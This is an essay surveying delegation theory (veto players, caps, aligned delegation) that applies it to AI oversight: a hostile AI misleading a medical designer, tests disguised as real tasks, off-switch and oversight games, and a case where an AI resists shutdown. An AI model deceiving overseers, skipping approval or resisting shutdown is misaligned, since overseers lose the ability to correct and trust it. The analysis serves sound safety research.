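Congress and the president can both gain because the agency tries to avoid intervention. As an illustration, suppose Congress wants 0, the president 0.2 and the agency 1. Intervening takes effort, so the president does it only if the agency's policy is more than 0.3 from his ideal. The agency then chooses 0.5 instead of 1, which is better for both the president and Congress. A president at 0.8 would leave the agency's choice of 1 alone, and Congress would gain nothing. A president at −1.5 would lead the agency to choose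 −1.2, which is worse for Congress than 1. This fits the finding in *Delegation and Positive-Sum Bureaucracies* that both branches are more likely to benefit when they are fairly closely aligned with each other and Congress is far from the agency.

The usual ally principle is based only on the gap between the principal's and agent's preferences. A principal may be able to tolerate a large gap if he broadly agrees with an outside reviewer who can veto the agent's proposals.

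### When a veto leads to better proposals

In the examples so far, the possible actions differ only in where they lie on a line, but actions can also differ in quality. A planning office that can refuse an extension may lead an architect to produce a better design, which benefits the homeowner. Hirsch and Shotts (2025) study this effect in politics in *Veto Players and Policy Development*.

In their model, a policy has a position *y* on the line and a quality *q*, which everyone values. A party with ideal point *x* gets a payoff of *q* − (*x* − *y*)² from it. Two *developers*, one on each side of the line, can write new policies. Each unit of quality reduces a developer's payoff by α, which is greater than 2. A decision-maker with an ideal point of 0 then proposes one of the available policies. Two veto players, again one on each side, can reject it, which leaves the status quo in place.

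Without veto players, a developer who faced no competition would add just enough quality to make the decision-maker indifferent between the new policy and his own ideal at zero quality, so he would gain nothing from her work. A veto player on the opposite side from the developer requires more quality. The developer's best position is then a weighted average of her own ideal point, with weight 1/α, and that veto player's, with weight 1 − 1/α.

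Suppose the developers are at −1 and 1, the veto players are at −0.3 and 0.3, α is 4 and the status quo is −0.2. The developer on the right wants change more, and she writes a policy at 0.025. This is further from the veto player at −0.3 than the status quo is, so she has to add quality of 0.096 to win his consent. The decision-maker's own position is very close to 0.025, so he gets nearly the full benefit of that quality. The developer on the left finds it isn't worth the effort to write a competing policy. The table, which follows from the paper's formulas, shows what happens when the veto players are more extreme.

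| Veto players' distance from 0 | Position of the new policy | Its quality | Decision-maker's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.096 | 0.095 |
| 0.4 | −0.050 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | −0.125 | 0.051 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | No new policy | None | −0.040 |

Without veto players, the two developers would compete, and the decision-maker's average payoff would be 0.072. Compared with that, he gains from veto players at a distance of 0.3 or 0.4 and loses from those at 0.5. At 0.6, even the more motivated developer gives up, and the status quo remains.

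Very moderate veto players can also hurt the decision-maker. Both developers may stay active, but they compete less hard because each knows that the other can't move policy very far. For veto players to help the decision-maker, the status quo also has to be some way from the centre. Hirsch and Shotts prove that if it is at 0, he is always better off without them.

Hirsch and Shotts (2015) state in *Veto Players and Policy Entrepreneurship*, an earlier version of the work, that a veto player can help only if his preferences counterbalance those of a potential developer. A veto player who wants what the developer wants has no reason to hold out for a better proposal.

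In Aghion and Tirole's model, an agent does less research when the principal can substitute his own project for hers. In Hirsch and Shotts's model, by contrast, quality belongs to one particular policy, so nobody can transfer it to a policy they prefer. A veto player can reject the developer's work but can't apply it to another policy, so he can demand higher quality without destroying her incentive to work.

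Hirsch and Shotts apply the model to the US Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes. The 41st and 60th most liberal senators are therefore effectively veto players, and since the 1970s they have moved apart faster than the typical members of the two parties. The model then predicts that one side will stop developing serious proposals and that eventually neither side will pass much. This broadly fits the Senate's history, but other explanations of polarisation would fit it too, and the comparison doesn't test the model against them.

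### Discretion under divided government

The evidence on delegation comes mostly from comparing periods of *unified government*, when one party holds the presidency and Congress, with periods of *divided government*. *Divided Government and the Design of Administrative Procedures* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1996) combined a formal model with an empirical test. Their 1999 book, *Delegating Powers*, used a much wider set of cases, 257 important federal laws passed between 1947 and 1992.

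For each law, they worked out what share of the main provisions gave authority to the executive. They then reduced this share in proportion to how many of 14 kinds of constraint the law contained, such as time limits, spending limits and reporting requirements. For example, if 25 per cent of a law's main provisions delegated authority and it contained 7 of the 14 constraints, its discretion score would be half that share, or 12.5 per cent. They found that Congress gave less discretion under divided government, as the ally principle predicts.

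The measure covers many policy areas in the same way, but it counts provisions without weighting them by importance. A single clause that lets a president decide when to use force could matter more than a dozen clauses about grant applications. The scores also measure the discretion written into a law, which may differ from the discretion an agency has in practice.

Huber and McCarty (2004), in *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, model bureaucracies that differ in *capacity*, meaning how reliably officials can carry out the actions they intend. An official with low capacity may break a rule even when she tries to follow it, so she has less reason to try.

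Suppose an official gains 0.6 from ignoring a limit but faces a certain penalty of 1 if she does. If her attempts to comply succeed 95 per cent of the time, trying reduces her expected penalty by 0.95, which is more than 0.6, so she tries. If they succeed only half the time, the reduction is 0.5, and she ignores the limit. (These numbers are illustrative, not Huber and McCarty's.) Two officials can therefore have the same discretion on paper, but only the more capable one tries to stay within it.

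Huber and McCarty conclude that the standard principles of delegation no longer hold when bureaucratic capacity is low. They also find that politicians in countries with low capacity have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy. The results for the United States, where federal agencies are comparatively capable, may therefore be a poor guide to these countries.

Other studies of divided government have reached mixed results, according to the notes on Volden's article. His model gives one reason to expect this, since the effect of disagreement depends on the old law, which researchers can't infer from party labels.

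### Two bills for one war

In the Iraq funding dispute that Kartik and colleagues use as an illustration, we can compare two bills that the same Congress wrote for the same president within a month. The first, H.R. 1591, required American troops to start leaving by 1 October, or by 1 July if the president could not certify that the Iraqi government was making progress. It set a goal of completing the withdrawal within 180 days. The House passed the final version by 218 votes to 208 and the Senate by 51 to 46.

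After President Bush's veto on 1 May, the House voted 222 to 203 to override him, far short of the two thirds needed. H.R. 2206, which he signed on 25 May, replaced the timetable with 18 benchmarks for the Iraqi government. It required the president to report in July and September and tied some economic aid to progress, but allowed him to waive that condition.

Congress had much the same members in late May as in April and relied on the same generals for information, so a change in the president's expertise is a poor explanation for the looser terms. The veto is a much better one. It is easier to distinguish the two explanations in this episode than in a comparison of laws from different decades.

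It is less clear which veto model the episode supports. Bush had said in advance that he would reject a timetable, so any room Congress offered him was hardly due to uncertainty about what he wanted. The episode looks more like an executive defending powers he already had. Congress had authorised the war in 2002 without setting an end date, and his veto blocked an attempt to take back some of that freedom. But he also needed new money, which a veto could not give him, so he couldn't rely on the old law alone, as the executive does in the example with caps.

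The episode is also not a clean three-party case, because the president held the veto and, as commander-in-chief, directed the agency that would use the discretion.

### Telling the motives apart

Party control is a weak test because it changes several gaps at once. When a president from the other party takes office, Congress disagrees more with the veto holder and, once the president has appointed new officials, with the agencies. Greater disagreement with the agencies gives Congress a reason to tighten the limits, but greater disagreement with the president may prevent it from doing so. Beliefs can change as well, and the λ example showed that two kinds of closer alignment can push discretion in opposite directions.

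Studying only the laws that pass creates another problem. Suppose there are 100 policy areas, half with no cap under the old law and half with a cap of 0.4. The president appoints the agency heads, so they share his bias.

If that bias is 0.1, the legislature wants a cap of 0.9 everywhere. The president accepts the cap in the 50 areas where it loosens the old law and vetoes it in the 50 where it would tighten the old law. A researcher who collects the new laws finds 50, each with a cap of 0.9. If the bias is 0.3, she finds 50 with a cap of 0.7. She correctly concludes that disagreement reduces discretion in the laws she collected, but her sample omits the other 50 areas, where the veto blocked new laws and kept discretion unlimited.

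Without a presidential veto, she would find 100 new laws, with the same caps of 0.9 and 0.7. The veto would therefore change the number of new laws but not their average discretion. A finding like Epstein and O'Halloran's is compatible with a veto that protects a great deal of discretion.

A better test would compare cases where the veto power changes but the executive's expertise doesn't. North Carolina's governor, for example, had no veto until 1997, and state agencies presumably knew no more about their work right after the change than before. If discretion depended only on expertise, it should have stayed the same. If the veto mattered, the governor should have kept or gained more discretion, particularly when the other party controlled the legislature. American states also differ in how large a majority is needed to override a governor, which allows a similar comparison, though states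 with weak vetoes may differ in other ways.

Such a study would have to record the discretion in every law in force, not just new ones, along with failed attempts to change it. It would also need separate measures of how far the governor's preferences are from the legislature's and how far the agencies' preferences are from each of theirs. Independent commissions could help because their members can stay when a new governor arrives, which changes the veto holder's preferences without changing the agent's.

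Even a clear effect of the veto could come either from old powers that the governor can defend or from the legislature's uncertainty about what he would sign. If uncertainty is the cause, the effect should be larger for governors whose views are hard to read, such as newcomers without a record. It should also appear where there is no old grant of power to protect. If old powers are the cause, the effect should be small there, because a governor gains nothing by falling back on a law that gave his agencies no room.

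## How much discretion should an agent of unknown alignment get?

So far, the principal in the expertise model has known the agent's bias. But a legislature that gets a new agency head, or a hospital that buys an AI system, often has to set limits with only a rough idea of what the agent wants.

### One cap for an uncertain bias

In the uniform case with quadratic loss, raising a cap *c* slightly changes the principal's expected loss at the rate *b*² − (1 − *c*)² if he knows the bias *b*. If he doesn't, he can average this rate over the biases he thinks possible. The best single cap is then

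*c* = 1 − √E[*b*²],

where E[*b*²] is the average of the squared bias. (This formula and the numbers in this part extend the earlier example and are not published results. The formula assumes that the bias is positive and never larger than the cap.)

Suppose the agent's bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The average squared bias is 0.085, so the best cap is 0.71. If the principal knew that the bias was 0.25, the average of the two, he would set the cap at 0.75. Uncertainty about the bias therefore reduces discretion here.

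This is because the harm from raising the cap grows with the square of the bias. It is sixteen times as large with a bias of 0.4 as with a bias of 0.1, while the benefit, (1 − *c*)², is the same for both. The larger bias therefore has more influence on the choice of a common cap.

Uncertainty about the agent's bias can also determine whether he should delegate without a cap. Delegating this way to an agent with a known bias of 0.25 gives him an expected loss of 0.063, compared with 0.083 if he decides alone. If the bias could be either 0.1 or 0.4, his expected loss rises to 0.085, slightly worse than deciding alone. The cap of 0.71 lowers that loss to 0.047.

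These effects depend on the curvature of his loss. With linear loss, the harm from raising the cap is proportional to the bias, so the best cap is 1 minus the average bias. He would then choose 0.75 whether or not he knew the bias.

The kind of uncertainty also matters. If the principal knows that the agent leans by 0.2 but not in which direction, he can set a cap of 0.8 and a floor of 0.2 and do as well as if he knew the direction. An agent who leans upwards never wants less than 0.2, and one who leans downwards never wants more than 0.8, so each limit affects only the agent it is meant for.

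Even a small chance of a very bad agent lowers the best cap considerably. Suppose the agent probably has no bias, but with probability *p* she always takes the highest action the principal permits. The best cap is then 1/(1 + √*p*). A 1 per cent chance lowers it from 1 to 0.91, and a 10 per cent chance lowers it to 0.76. Setting the cap slightly below 1 does little harm if the agent is unbiased, because she rarely wants an action that close to 1, and when she does, the cap moves her only slightly. If she is the bad agent, the principal gains from the lower cap in nearly every state.

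### Why a veto reverses the effect

In the veto model's examples with normal distributions, more uncertainty lowered the floor and so gave the veto holder more discretion. In both models, the principal adjusts mainly to the people who are badly aligned with him, because mistakes about them harm him most, and greater uncertainty makes such people more likely. He therefore narrows the menu for an agent, because a strongly biased one would go further with a wider menu, but widens it for a veto holder, because a reluctant one would veto if the menu were narrower.

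Both patterns can fail when some people are so badly aligned that adjusting the limit for them is pointless. A proposer may give up on a veto holder who would accept almost nothing, and make a tougher offer to the rest. Similarly, an agent whose bias is larger than the cap already takes the cap in every state, so an even larger bias does no further harm. Uncertainty can then increase discretion. An agent with a known bias of 0.45 gets a cap of 0.55, whereas one whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.9 gets a cap of 0.59, even though the average bias is the same.

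### Letting the agent choose her limits

A principal who doesn't know the agent's bias can't learn it by offering several sets of limits if they are all caps. He would like to give a mildly biased agent a cap of 0.9 and a strongly biased one a cap of 0.6, but both would choose 0.9.

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) finds that the principal can sometimes separate two types of agent with different biases by putting a gap in one of the menus he offers. In the model, the agent knows her bias when she chooses a menu but learns the state only afterwards. The state is uniformly distributed and independent of her bias.

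As an illustration, suppose both sides have linear loss and the bias is again 0.1 or 0.4. The best single cap is 0.75. The principal could instead offer these two menus:

- everything up to 0.4, and everything from 0.6 to 0.75
- everything from 0.4 to 0.74

The strongly biased agent never wants an action below 0.4, so with the second menu she loses only the last 0.01 at the top, and she accepts that loss to avoid the gap. The mildly biased agent wants an action below 0.4 in almost a third of the states, so she prefers the first menu despite the gap.

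With linear loss, this gap doesn't hurt the principal, because it moves some of the mildly biased agent's decisions down and others up by the same amount on average, and none of them ends up below what he wants. He therefore gets a lower cap for the strongly biased agent without a greater loss from the mildly biased one. In this example, the benefit is less than half of one per cent of his expected loss.

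With quadratic loss, the gap adds as much to the principal's loss as to the agent's, and the principal is better off with a single cap. Tanner proves this for any number of possible biases, and for losses that curve more steeply than quadratic loss. If the loss is the distance raised to a power below 2, and every possible bias is less than 1/2, some agents should get a menu with a gap. Mylovanov's veto with a suitable default is then not enough, because it gives every agent the same menu.

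When the principal does offer a choice, the less biased agent picks the menu with the more extreme options. In Tanner's political example, a moderate committee chooses rules that allow bolder bills but forbid those in the middle, while a more ideological committee chooses the safer-looking range. An agent's wish for permission to do something drastic is therefore not always a sign of bad intentions. Regulators have offered similar choices, and Tanner mentions the regional American telephone companies, which could choose between price caps and earnings-sharing plans.

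The ally principle holds for the best common menu. If the agent becomes less likely to exceed any given level of bias, the menu grows or stays the same. This condition is much weaker than the likelihood-ratio shift required in the veto model, where a similar improvement could lead the proposer to give more or less discretion. The weaker condition is enough here because raising the cap always does at least as much harm when the agent is more biased. In the veto model, the effect on the proposer of raising the floor doesn't move in one direction as the veto holder's ideal changes.

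### Protection against the worst preferences

Tanner's principal knows how likely each bias is. Frankel (2014), in *Aligned Delegation*, studies a principal who doesn't, and who wants the rule that performs best under the worst preferences the agent might have. If there is only one decision and the bias could be of any size, the principal should give the agent no discretion and order the action he thinks best. But if the agent makes several decisions, the principal can link them.

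Suppose a teacher grades two students whose work deserves 0.2 and 0.6. The school requires only that the grades add up to 1. A generous teacher with a bias of 0.3 would like to give 0.5 and 0.9, which exceeds the required total by 0.4. Because her loss is quadratic, she takes 0.2 off each grade and gives 0.3 and 0.7. A strict teacher with a bias of −0.1 would like to give 0.1 and 0.5, so she adds 0.2 to each and also gives 0.3 and 0.7. The school would choose the same grades if it saw the work and had to keep to the same total.

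Frankel calls such a rule *aligned delegation*, because every possible agent acts as if she shared the principal's preferences. A fixed total, or *budget*, achieves this when the agent's bias is the same in every decision. It also gives the principal the best worst-case outcome if the bias could be arbitrarily large. Under any rule that let the agent influence the total, a sufficiently biased agent would push it as far as she could, regardless of what the students deserved.

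A budget doesn't protect the school from a teacher who gives everyone a B, or one who exaggerates small differences. If the school can't rule out such teachers, it should set the grades in advance and ask the teacher only to rank the students. With two students, it would give 1/3 to the weaker and 2/3 to the stronger. Any teacher who agrees that better work deserves a better grade will then rank them honestly. If she has to grade each student before seeing the next one's work, the school can give her a *quota*, a list of grades that she must use up. Guaranteeing aligned delegation in this case requires both the school and the teacher to have a form of quadratic loss, because she must compare the student in front of her with her expectations of the others.

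An earlier draft, Frankel (2011), calculates how well these rules work when the states are independent and uniform. The table gives the share of the possible benefit that the principal obtains. At 0 per cent he does as well as with his best guess, and at 100 per cent he gets his ideal every time.

| Number of decisions | Ranking | Budget, all states known first | Quota, one decision at a time | Budget, one decision at a time |
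|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 19% | 25% |
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 31% | 39% |

If the agent knows the states for all ten decisions before making any of them, a budget captures 90 per cent of the benefit. The principal's expected loss is 0.008 per decision, however large the agent's bias is. This is slightly less than the loss from setting the best cap on each decision separately for an agent with a known bias of 0.1.

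The amount of discretion under these rules depends less on how biased the agent probably is than on which kinds of bias the principal can rule out. He has to fix only the total of the actions if he knows that the bias is constant, but he has to fix every action on the list if he knows only that she prefers higher actions in higher states.

The weakness of these rules is that they use none of the agent's information about the overall level. If the whole class does excellent work one year, the teacher can't raise the average grade. At the extreme, if every student deserves the same grade, a budget does no better than the school's best guess, because the teacher has no differences to report. The rules therefore work well when there are many decisions and their circumstances vary independently.

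### An AI that might want to do harm

In the expertise model, even a biased agent wants something related to what the principal wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) consider an AI that either shares the designer's aims completely or wants the opposite. The designer decides himself which patients to treat, but asks the AI how certain attributes of the patients relate to their need for treatment. He controls the AI's influence by choosing which attributes it may use.

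In the main example, 40 per cent of patients need a risky treatment, and the designer can't tell which ones. He gains 1 for each patient he treats who needs it, loses 1 for each he treats who doesn't, and gets 0 for each he leaves untreated. Without the AI he treats nobody, because most patients don't need the treatment.

Suppose he lets the AI use an attribute that 40 per cent of patients have. In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and the AI reports this. He treats them and gets an average of 0.4 per patient across the population.

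In the worst case, the attribute is just as informative, but the AI reports that none of the patients with it need treatment and that two thirds of the other 60 per cent do. The designer can't catch the lie by checking it against his data, because two thirds of 60 per cent is 40 per cent, the overall rate he expects. He treats the 60 per cent without the attribute, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6.

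The AI can do more harm in the worst case than good in the best case because it can choose which group to lie about. The designer can prevent this by using a rarer attribute to divide the patients. If slightly less than 20 per cent of patients have the attribute, the group without it is so large that fewer than half its members would need treatment even if it contained everyone who does. The AI then can't make a convincing case for treating that group. It can influence only the treatment of the smaller group, where it can do about 0.2 of good or harm.

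Fudenberg and Liang call these choices *trust*, *hedge* and *distrust*. A designer who weights the best case by the probability that the AI is aligned, and the worst case by the probability that it is misaligned, should choose among them as follows.

| Choice | What the AI may use | Best case | Worst case | Best if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | An attribute that 40% have | 0.4 | −0.6 | below 1/3 |
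| Hedge | An attribute that just under 20% have | 0.2 | −0.2 | between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Distrust | Nothing | 0 | 0 | above 1/2 |

These choices form the corners of the *efficient frontier*, where he can't improve the best case without making the worst case worse. Going from distrust to hedging adds 0.2 to the best case and takes 0.2 from the worst. Going on to full trust adds another 0.2 to the best case but takes 0.4 from the worst, so he needs more confidence in the AI to take the second step.

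If the designer already knows that some groups of patients need treatment more often than others, he can rely on the AI more in some groups than in others. As he grows more suspicious of the AI, he first restricts it in the groups where he loses least by hedging. Suppose 65 per cent of one group need treatment and 52 per cent of another.

- In the 65 per cent group, hedging lowers the best case only from 0.65 to 0.60 and raises the worst case from −0.35 to 0. He should hedge once the chance of misalignment is above 12.5 per cent.
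- In the 52 per cent group, hedging lowers the best case from 0.52 to 0.08 and raises the worst case from −0.48 to 0. He should wait until the chance is about 48 per cent.

The difference arises because the designer already knows more about the first group from his own data. He can let the AI influence his decision about 30 per cent of these patients and still stop it from misleading him about most of them. In the second group, where the odds of need are close to even, he has to limit its influence to 4 per cent of patients to get the same protection.

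Among groups where between a third and two thirds need treatment, he therefore starts hedging first in the most lopsided groups and last in the most balanced. Outside that range he never needs to hedge, because the AI can't choose which side to lie about. In every group, he stops using the AI once the chance of misalignment passes 1/2.

He can rely on a suspect AI at a higher chance of misalignment if he knows something about the attribute. Suppose 30 per cent of patients need treatment, and he can find an attribute that might prove that a patient needs treatment but could never rule it out. Some patients will then benefit even if the AI directs him to the worst possible group. By the formulas in *Friend or Foe*, the best attribute of this kind makes the AI worth using until the chance of misalignment reaches 71 per cent.

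The thresholds depend on the assumption that the attribute is as useful as possible in the best case and as dangerous as possible in the worst. If the attribute in the 40/60 example had nothing to do with need, an honest AI would add nothing, but a hostile one could still trick the designer into treating the larger group, for a payoff of −0.12. The designer should then give the AI no information, even if he were almost sure it was aligned. Fudenberg and Liang also leave open the case of partial alignment, which is standard in the rest of delegation theory.

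Another response to uncertainty is to test the AI before relying on it. According to Fudenberg and Liang, Chen and co-authors (2024) propose mixing tests with real tasks so that an AI with imperfect memory can't tell them apart, which makes misaligned systems either reveal their misalignment or behave well.

### Every decision, or one kind of decision

How well aligned an agent has to be also depends on the range of decisions the principal delegates. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) compare delegating every decision that could arise with delegating decisions of a particular kind. They assume that both parties maximise expected utility and that the principal is uncertain about the agent's beliefs and values.

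The principal will be willing to delegate every decision only if alignment is nearly perfect. Herrmann and colleagues prove that, if the set of possible options is rich enough, the agent must share every strict preference the principal would have after learning what she believes and values. To see why, suppose they would still disagree about one pair of options in some situation. He could then face a choice between just those two, which differ only in that situation. She would pick the wrong one, and any good decisions she might make elsewhere would be irrelevant to this choice.

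In Holmström's uniform case, delegating to an agent with a bias of 0.1 and no cap gives the principal an expected loss of 0.010, compared with 0.083 if he decides alone, so he should delegate. But if he already knows that the state is 0.5, the agent has no information to add and will still choose 0.6, so he should decide himself.

Even an agent with the same values as the principal can fail the stricter test. Suppose the principal thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent and may be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains, at a price he doesn't yet know. The agent will tell him the chance is either 60 or 40 per cent. He believes she is far too cautious, and that rain is certain if she says 60 and impossible if she says 40.

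If the price is between 0.4 and 0.6, she buys the bet when it is going to rain and refuses otherwise, which is better than he could do alone. At any other price she makes the same choice he would have made. He should therefore let her decide on any bet about rain. But if the price is 0.9 and he hears her say 60 per cent, he will want to buy and she will refuse. He can rationally delegate to her even if he disagrees with some of her choices.

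For a given kind of decision, Herrmann and colleagues weigh alignment against *accuracy*, or how good the agent's beliefs are. Suppose the principal faces gambles that are equally likely to win or lose 10, and he can't tell which will win, so he expects 0 on average. An honest adviser who judges 60 per cent of them correctly would earn him 1 per gamble. Another adviser judges 90 per cent correctly, but earns a commission and accepts 30 per cent of the gambles she expects to lose. She would still earn him 2.8. (These numbers are illustrative.)

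They also consider the agent's *reach*, meaning the decisions and options open to the agent but not to the principal. In their example, Alice can open any of three boxes with uncertain contents, and Bob can open those three and two better ones. Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each decision is equally likely to concern any of the boxes that the person deciding can reach. Alice would earn 0.67 on average and Bob 1.9, so she should delegate to him even if he kept 1 per decision for himself.

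When both parties face the same decisions, Herrmann and colleagues score each party by its expected losses from mistakes, counting a missed gain as a loss. A lower score is better, and the scores rank the parties in the same order as their average payoffs. When the parties face different decisions, the score also subtracts the gains from winning gambles that each party accepts. Missing a gain of 10 instead of taking it then raises the score by 20, while accepting a loss of 10 instead of declining it raises the score by only 10. Because missed gains count twice, the score can rank the parties differently from their average payoffs. Comparing average payoffs directly, as with Alice and Bob above, avoids this double counting.

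Greater reach can also make delegation more dangerous, since the agent may be able to take much worse actions. The menu models avoid this problem because the principal decides which actions are available. But a cap of 0.7 protects him only if the agent can't find a way to take 0.9.

If similar decisions come up repeatedly, the principal can try both delegating and not delegating, and learn which works better. In preliminary simulations by Herrmann and colleagues, a standard learning method moved towards the best policy over time. They warn that trial and error becomes less useful as the stakes rise, because even one mistake could do too much harm.

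## What follows for AI systems whose actions people can block?

People can often block what an AI system does by refusing permission beforehand or stopping it partway. Whether closer alignment should then bring more discretion depends on whether the system is the agent and people are the proposer, or the reverse.

Suppose a shop lets an AI system settle customers' complaints with refunds of up to £200, and a manager can refuse any refund. The AI has read each complaint and the manager hasn't, so the AI is the expert agent and the shop is the principal with a veto. The shop then has a reason to raise the limit if it gets better evidence that the AI decides as the shop would want. The exceptions from earlier sections still apply, including Marino's on bad projects, Fudenberg and Liang's on a possibly hostile AI, and Herrmann and colleagues' on the kind of decision.

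Suppose an AI travel assistant draws up a list of hotels, and the customer books one or none. If the assistant's owner earns more from expensive hotels and built it to sell them, the AI is the proposer and the customer holds the veto. The reversal that Kartik and colleagues found then concerns how closely the customer's preferences align with the assistant's goal. If the assistant expects her to like expensive hotels, it should leave out the cheaper ones.

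This second point is an inference from an economic model, not a finding about AI systems. One could test it by giving the same assistant two customers, one who usually accepts expensive suggestions and one who usually refuses them, and comparing the lists it offers each of them.

The inference also holds only if the assistant pursues something the customer doesn't want. In the λ example, a proposer who wants exactly what the veto holder wants permits everything, however likely she is to agree with him. Better alignment of the AI therefore points towards more discretion in both roles, with the AI getting more latitude as an agent and offering the person more choice as a proposer.

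One system can have both roles. A coding agent is an agent in the economic sense when it runs commands within its permissions, and a proposer when it presents a plan for approval.

### When is it worth asking first?

So far we have assumed that the AI must submit to the veto. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when it would do so voluntarily. In its model, a robot can carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait while a person decides whether to switch it off. The action is worth *U* to the person. The robot wants what is best for her but is unsure of *U*, while she knows whether *U* is positive.

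Acting at once is worth E[*U*], and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the person allows the action when it helps her and stops it when it doesn't. This is at least max(E[*U*], 0), because she can decide case by case, while the robot has to make one choice for all cases.

For example, suppose the action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 4 and waiting is worth 7. The difference of 3 is the expected harm that the person prevents.

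She prevents it only because her decision depends on *U*. If she switched the robot off half the time at random, waiting would be worth 2, and the robot would do better to act. Her mistakes can also make acting better than waiting. The table assumes she misjudges good and bad actions equally often.

| Chance that the action is good | Acting at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Waiting, if she errs 10% of the time | Waiting, if she errs 40% of the time |
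|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the person errs less often than the robot would by always acting. A person who errs 10 per cent of the time is worth consulting in the first row but not in the second. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for instance, that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

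The robot's confidence therefore matters as well as its aims. Suppose its aims match the person's exactly, but it believes that the action is 95 per cent likely to be good when the true figure is 70 per cent. If the person errs 10 per cent of the time, the robot will act without waiting for her decision, which is worth 4 on average, although waiting would be worth 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a person who errs more often when less is at stake. Under their formula, someone who errs 27 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 errs 48 per cent of the time when they are 1 and 12 per cent when they are 20. If the action has a 70 per cent chance of being good, the robot should consult this person when the stakes are 10 or 20 but not when they are 1. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of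 human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

In the models of organisations, a biased agent exaggerated because the principal kept a veto. This problem doesn't arise in the off-switch game because the robot has no aims of its own.

### Acting or asking, trusting or overseeing

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) turns this single decision into a repeated one. At each step, the AI has a proposed action and chooses whether to take it or ask first. At the same time, the person chooses whether to trust the AI or oversee it. If the AI asks and the person oversees, she can approve the action, replace it or shut the system down. In every other case, the action goes ahead.

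The person therefore can't override an action that the AI did not refer to her. Overman and Bayati chose this assumption to represent settings where forced intervention is impractical or impossible. It makes her veto much weaker than that of a customer or a president.

Their main theorem gives conditions under which she can safely leave that choice to the AI. The first is that the game is a *Markov potential game*, which lets us write the two sides' long-run payoffs as

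AI's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the person's policy

person's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the AI's policy

where Φ is the same in both lines. The second condition, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that the person's extra term doesn't fall when the AI switches from asking to acting. Under these conditions, if the AI does at least as well by acting as by asking in some situation, the switch can't make the person worse off.

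In the proof, the person's policy stays the same, so the AI's extra term doesn't change, and any gain to the AI must come from a rise in Φ. The person gets the same rise, plus a change in her own term that is zero or positive.

The conditions thus directly imply that the person gains at least as much as the AI when it stops asking. Suppose instead that the AI earns a bonus for speed, so that when it acts without asking, it gains 2 and the person loses 1. Her extra term then falls by 3, which the ask-burden assumption rules out. Overman and Bayati present the conditions as a specification for designers who can choose the incentives. The theorem is useful for that purpose, but it doesn't help someone who has to find out what incentives an existing system has.

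The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides the same reward. In one of their tests, the penalty is 50 for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The table shows the shared payoff from one step, assuming for illustration that the AI's action has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe and that oversight removes the danger.

| | Person trusts | Person oversees |
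|---|---|---|
| AI acts | −5.0 | −5.1 |
| AI asks | −5.1 | −0.2 |

Both sides prefer that the AI ask and the person oversee. But asking only adds a burden if the person trusts the AI, and overseeing only adds a burden if the AI acts without asking. "Act and trust" is therefore also an equilibrium, although it is far worse for both. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe policy with as little oversight as possible exists and that neither side can improve on it by making a safe change alone, but this doesn't guarantee that the two sides will reach it.

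The guarantee also weakens quickly if the rewards differ. If each side's reward includes a private part of at most κ per step, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the AI switches to acting, where γ is the weight on the next step relative to the present one. With γ at 0.99, this limit is 400κ. If the private part is up to 0.1 per step, the person could lose as much as 40, almost as much as from an unsafe action.

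Training led to the good equilibrium in the experiments. In a small grid world, the AI had learned a route before the experimenters placed lava across it. The overseer could only substitute a random safe move, but after training, the AI and overseer reached the goal without touching the lava. The overseer intervened in about 28 per cent of steps.

A second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an AI assistant handles tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. Another language model, trained on the same reward as the assistant, played the human overseer. After training, the assistant asked the overseer in 99.4 per cent of risky situations and 3.9 per cent of safe ones, and the overseer chose to oversee at similar rates. The experiment shows that two such models can learn to coordinate, but not whether people would oversee as selectively.

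### When the AI knows about the danger

The person in the off-switch game knows whether the action would help her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption, and according to Overman and Bayati it shows that private information can lead even an aligned AI to resist shutdown. For example, the AI may have seen data proving that an action is worth 10, while the person, who can't check the data, thinks it is worth −2 and would refuse. Acting is worth 10 and waiting for her decision is worth 0, but she can't tell this AI from one that has misread the data.

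In *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026), only the person knows what she values, and only the AI knows whether its proposed action is dangerous. In the main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch an item at high speed. The operator would gain 430 on average if the shelf is sound and lose 840 if it isn't. Only the robot's sensors can detect that a bracket has partly collapsed.

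The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of danger, so she expects to gain 49 and would let the robot go ahead. If she doesn't treat a request for oversight as a warning, she will trust the robot even when it asks. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so the robot doesn't ask, and the load falls, even though they have the same goal and the robot knows about the danger.

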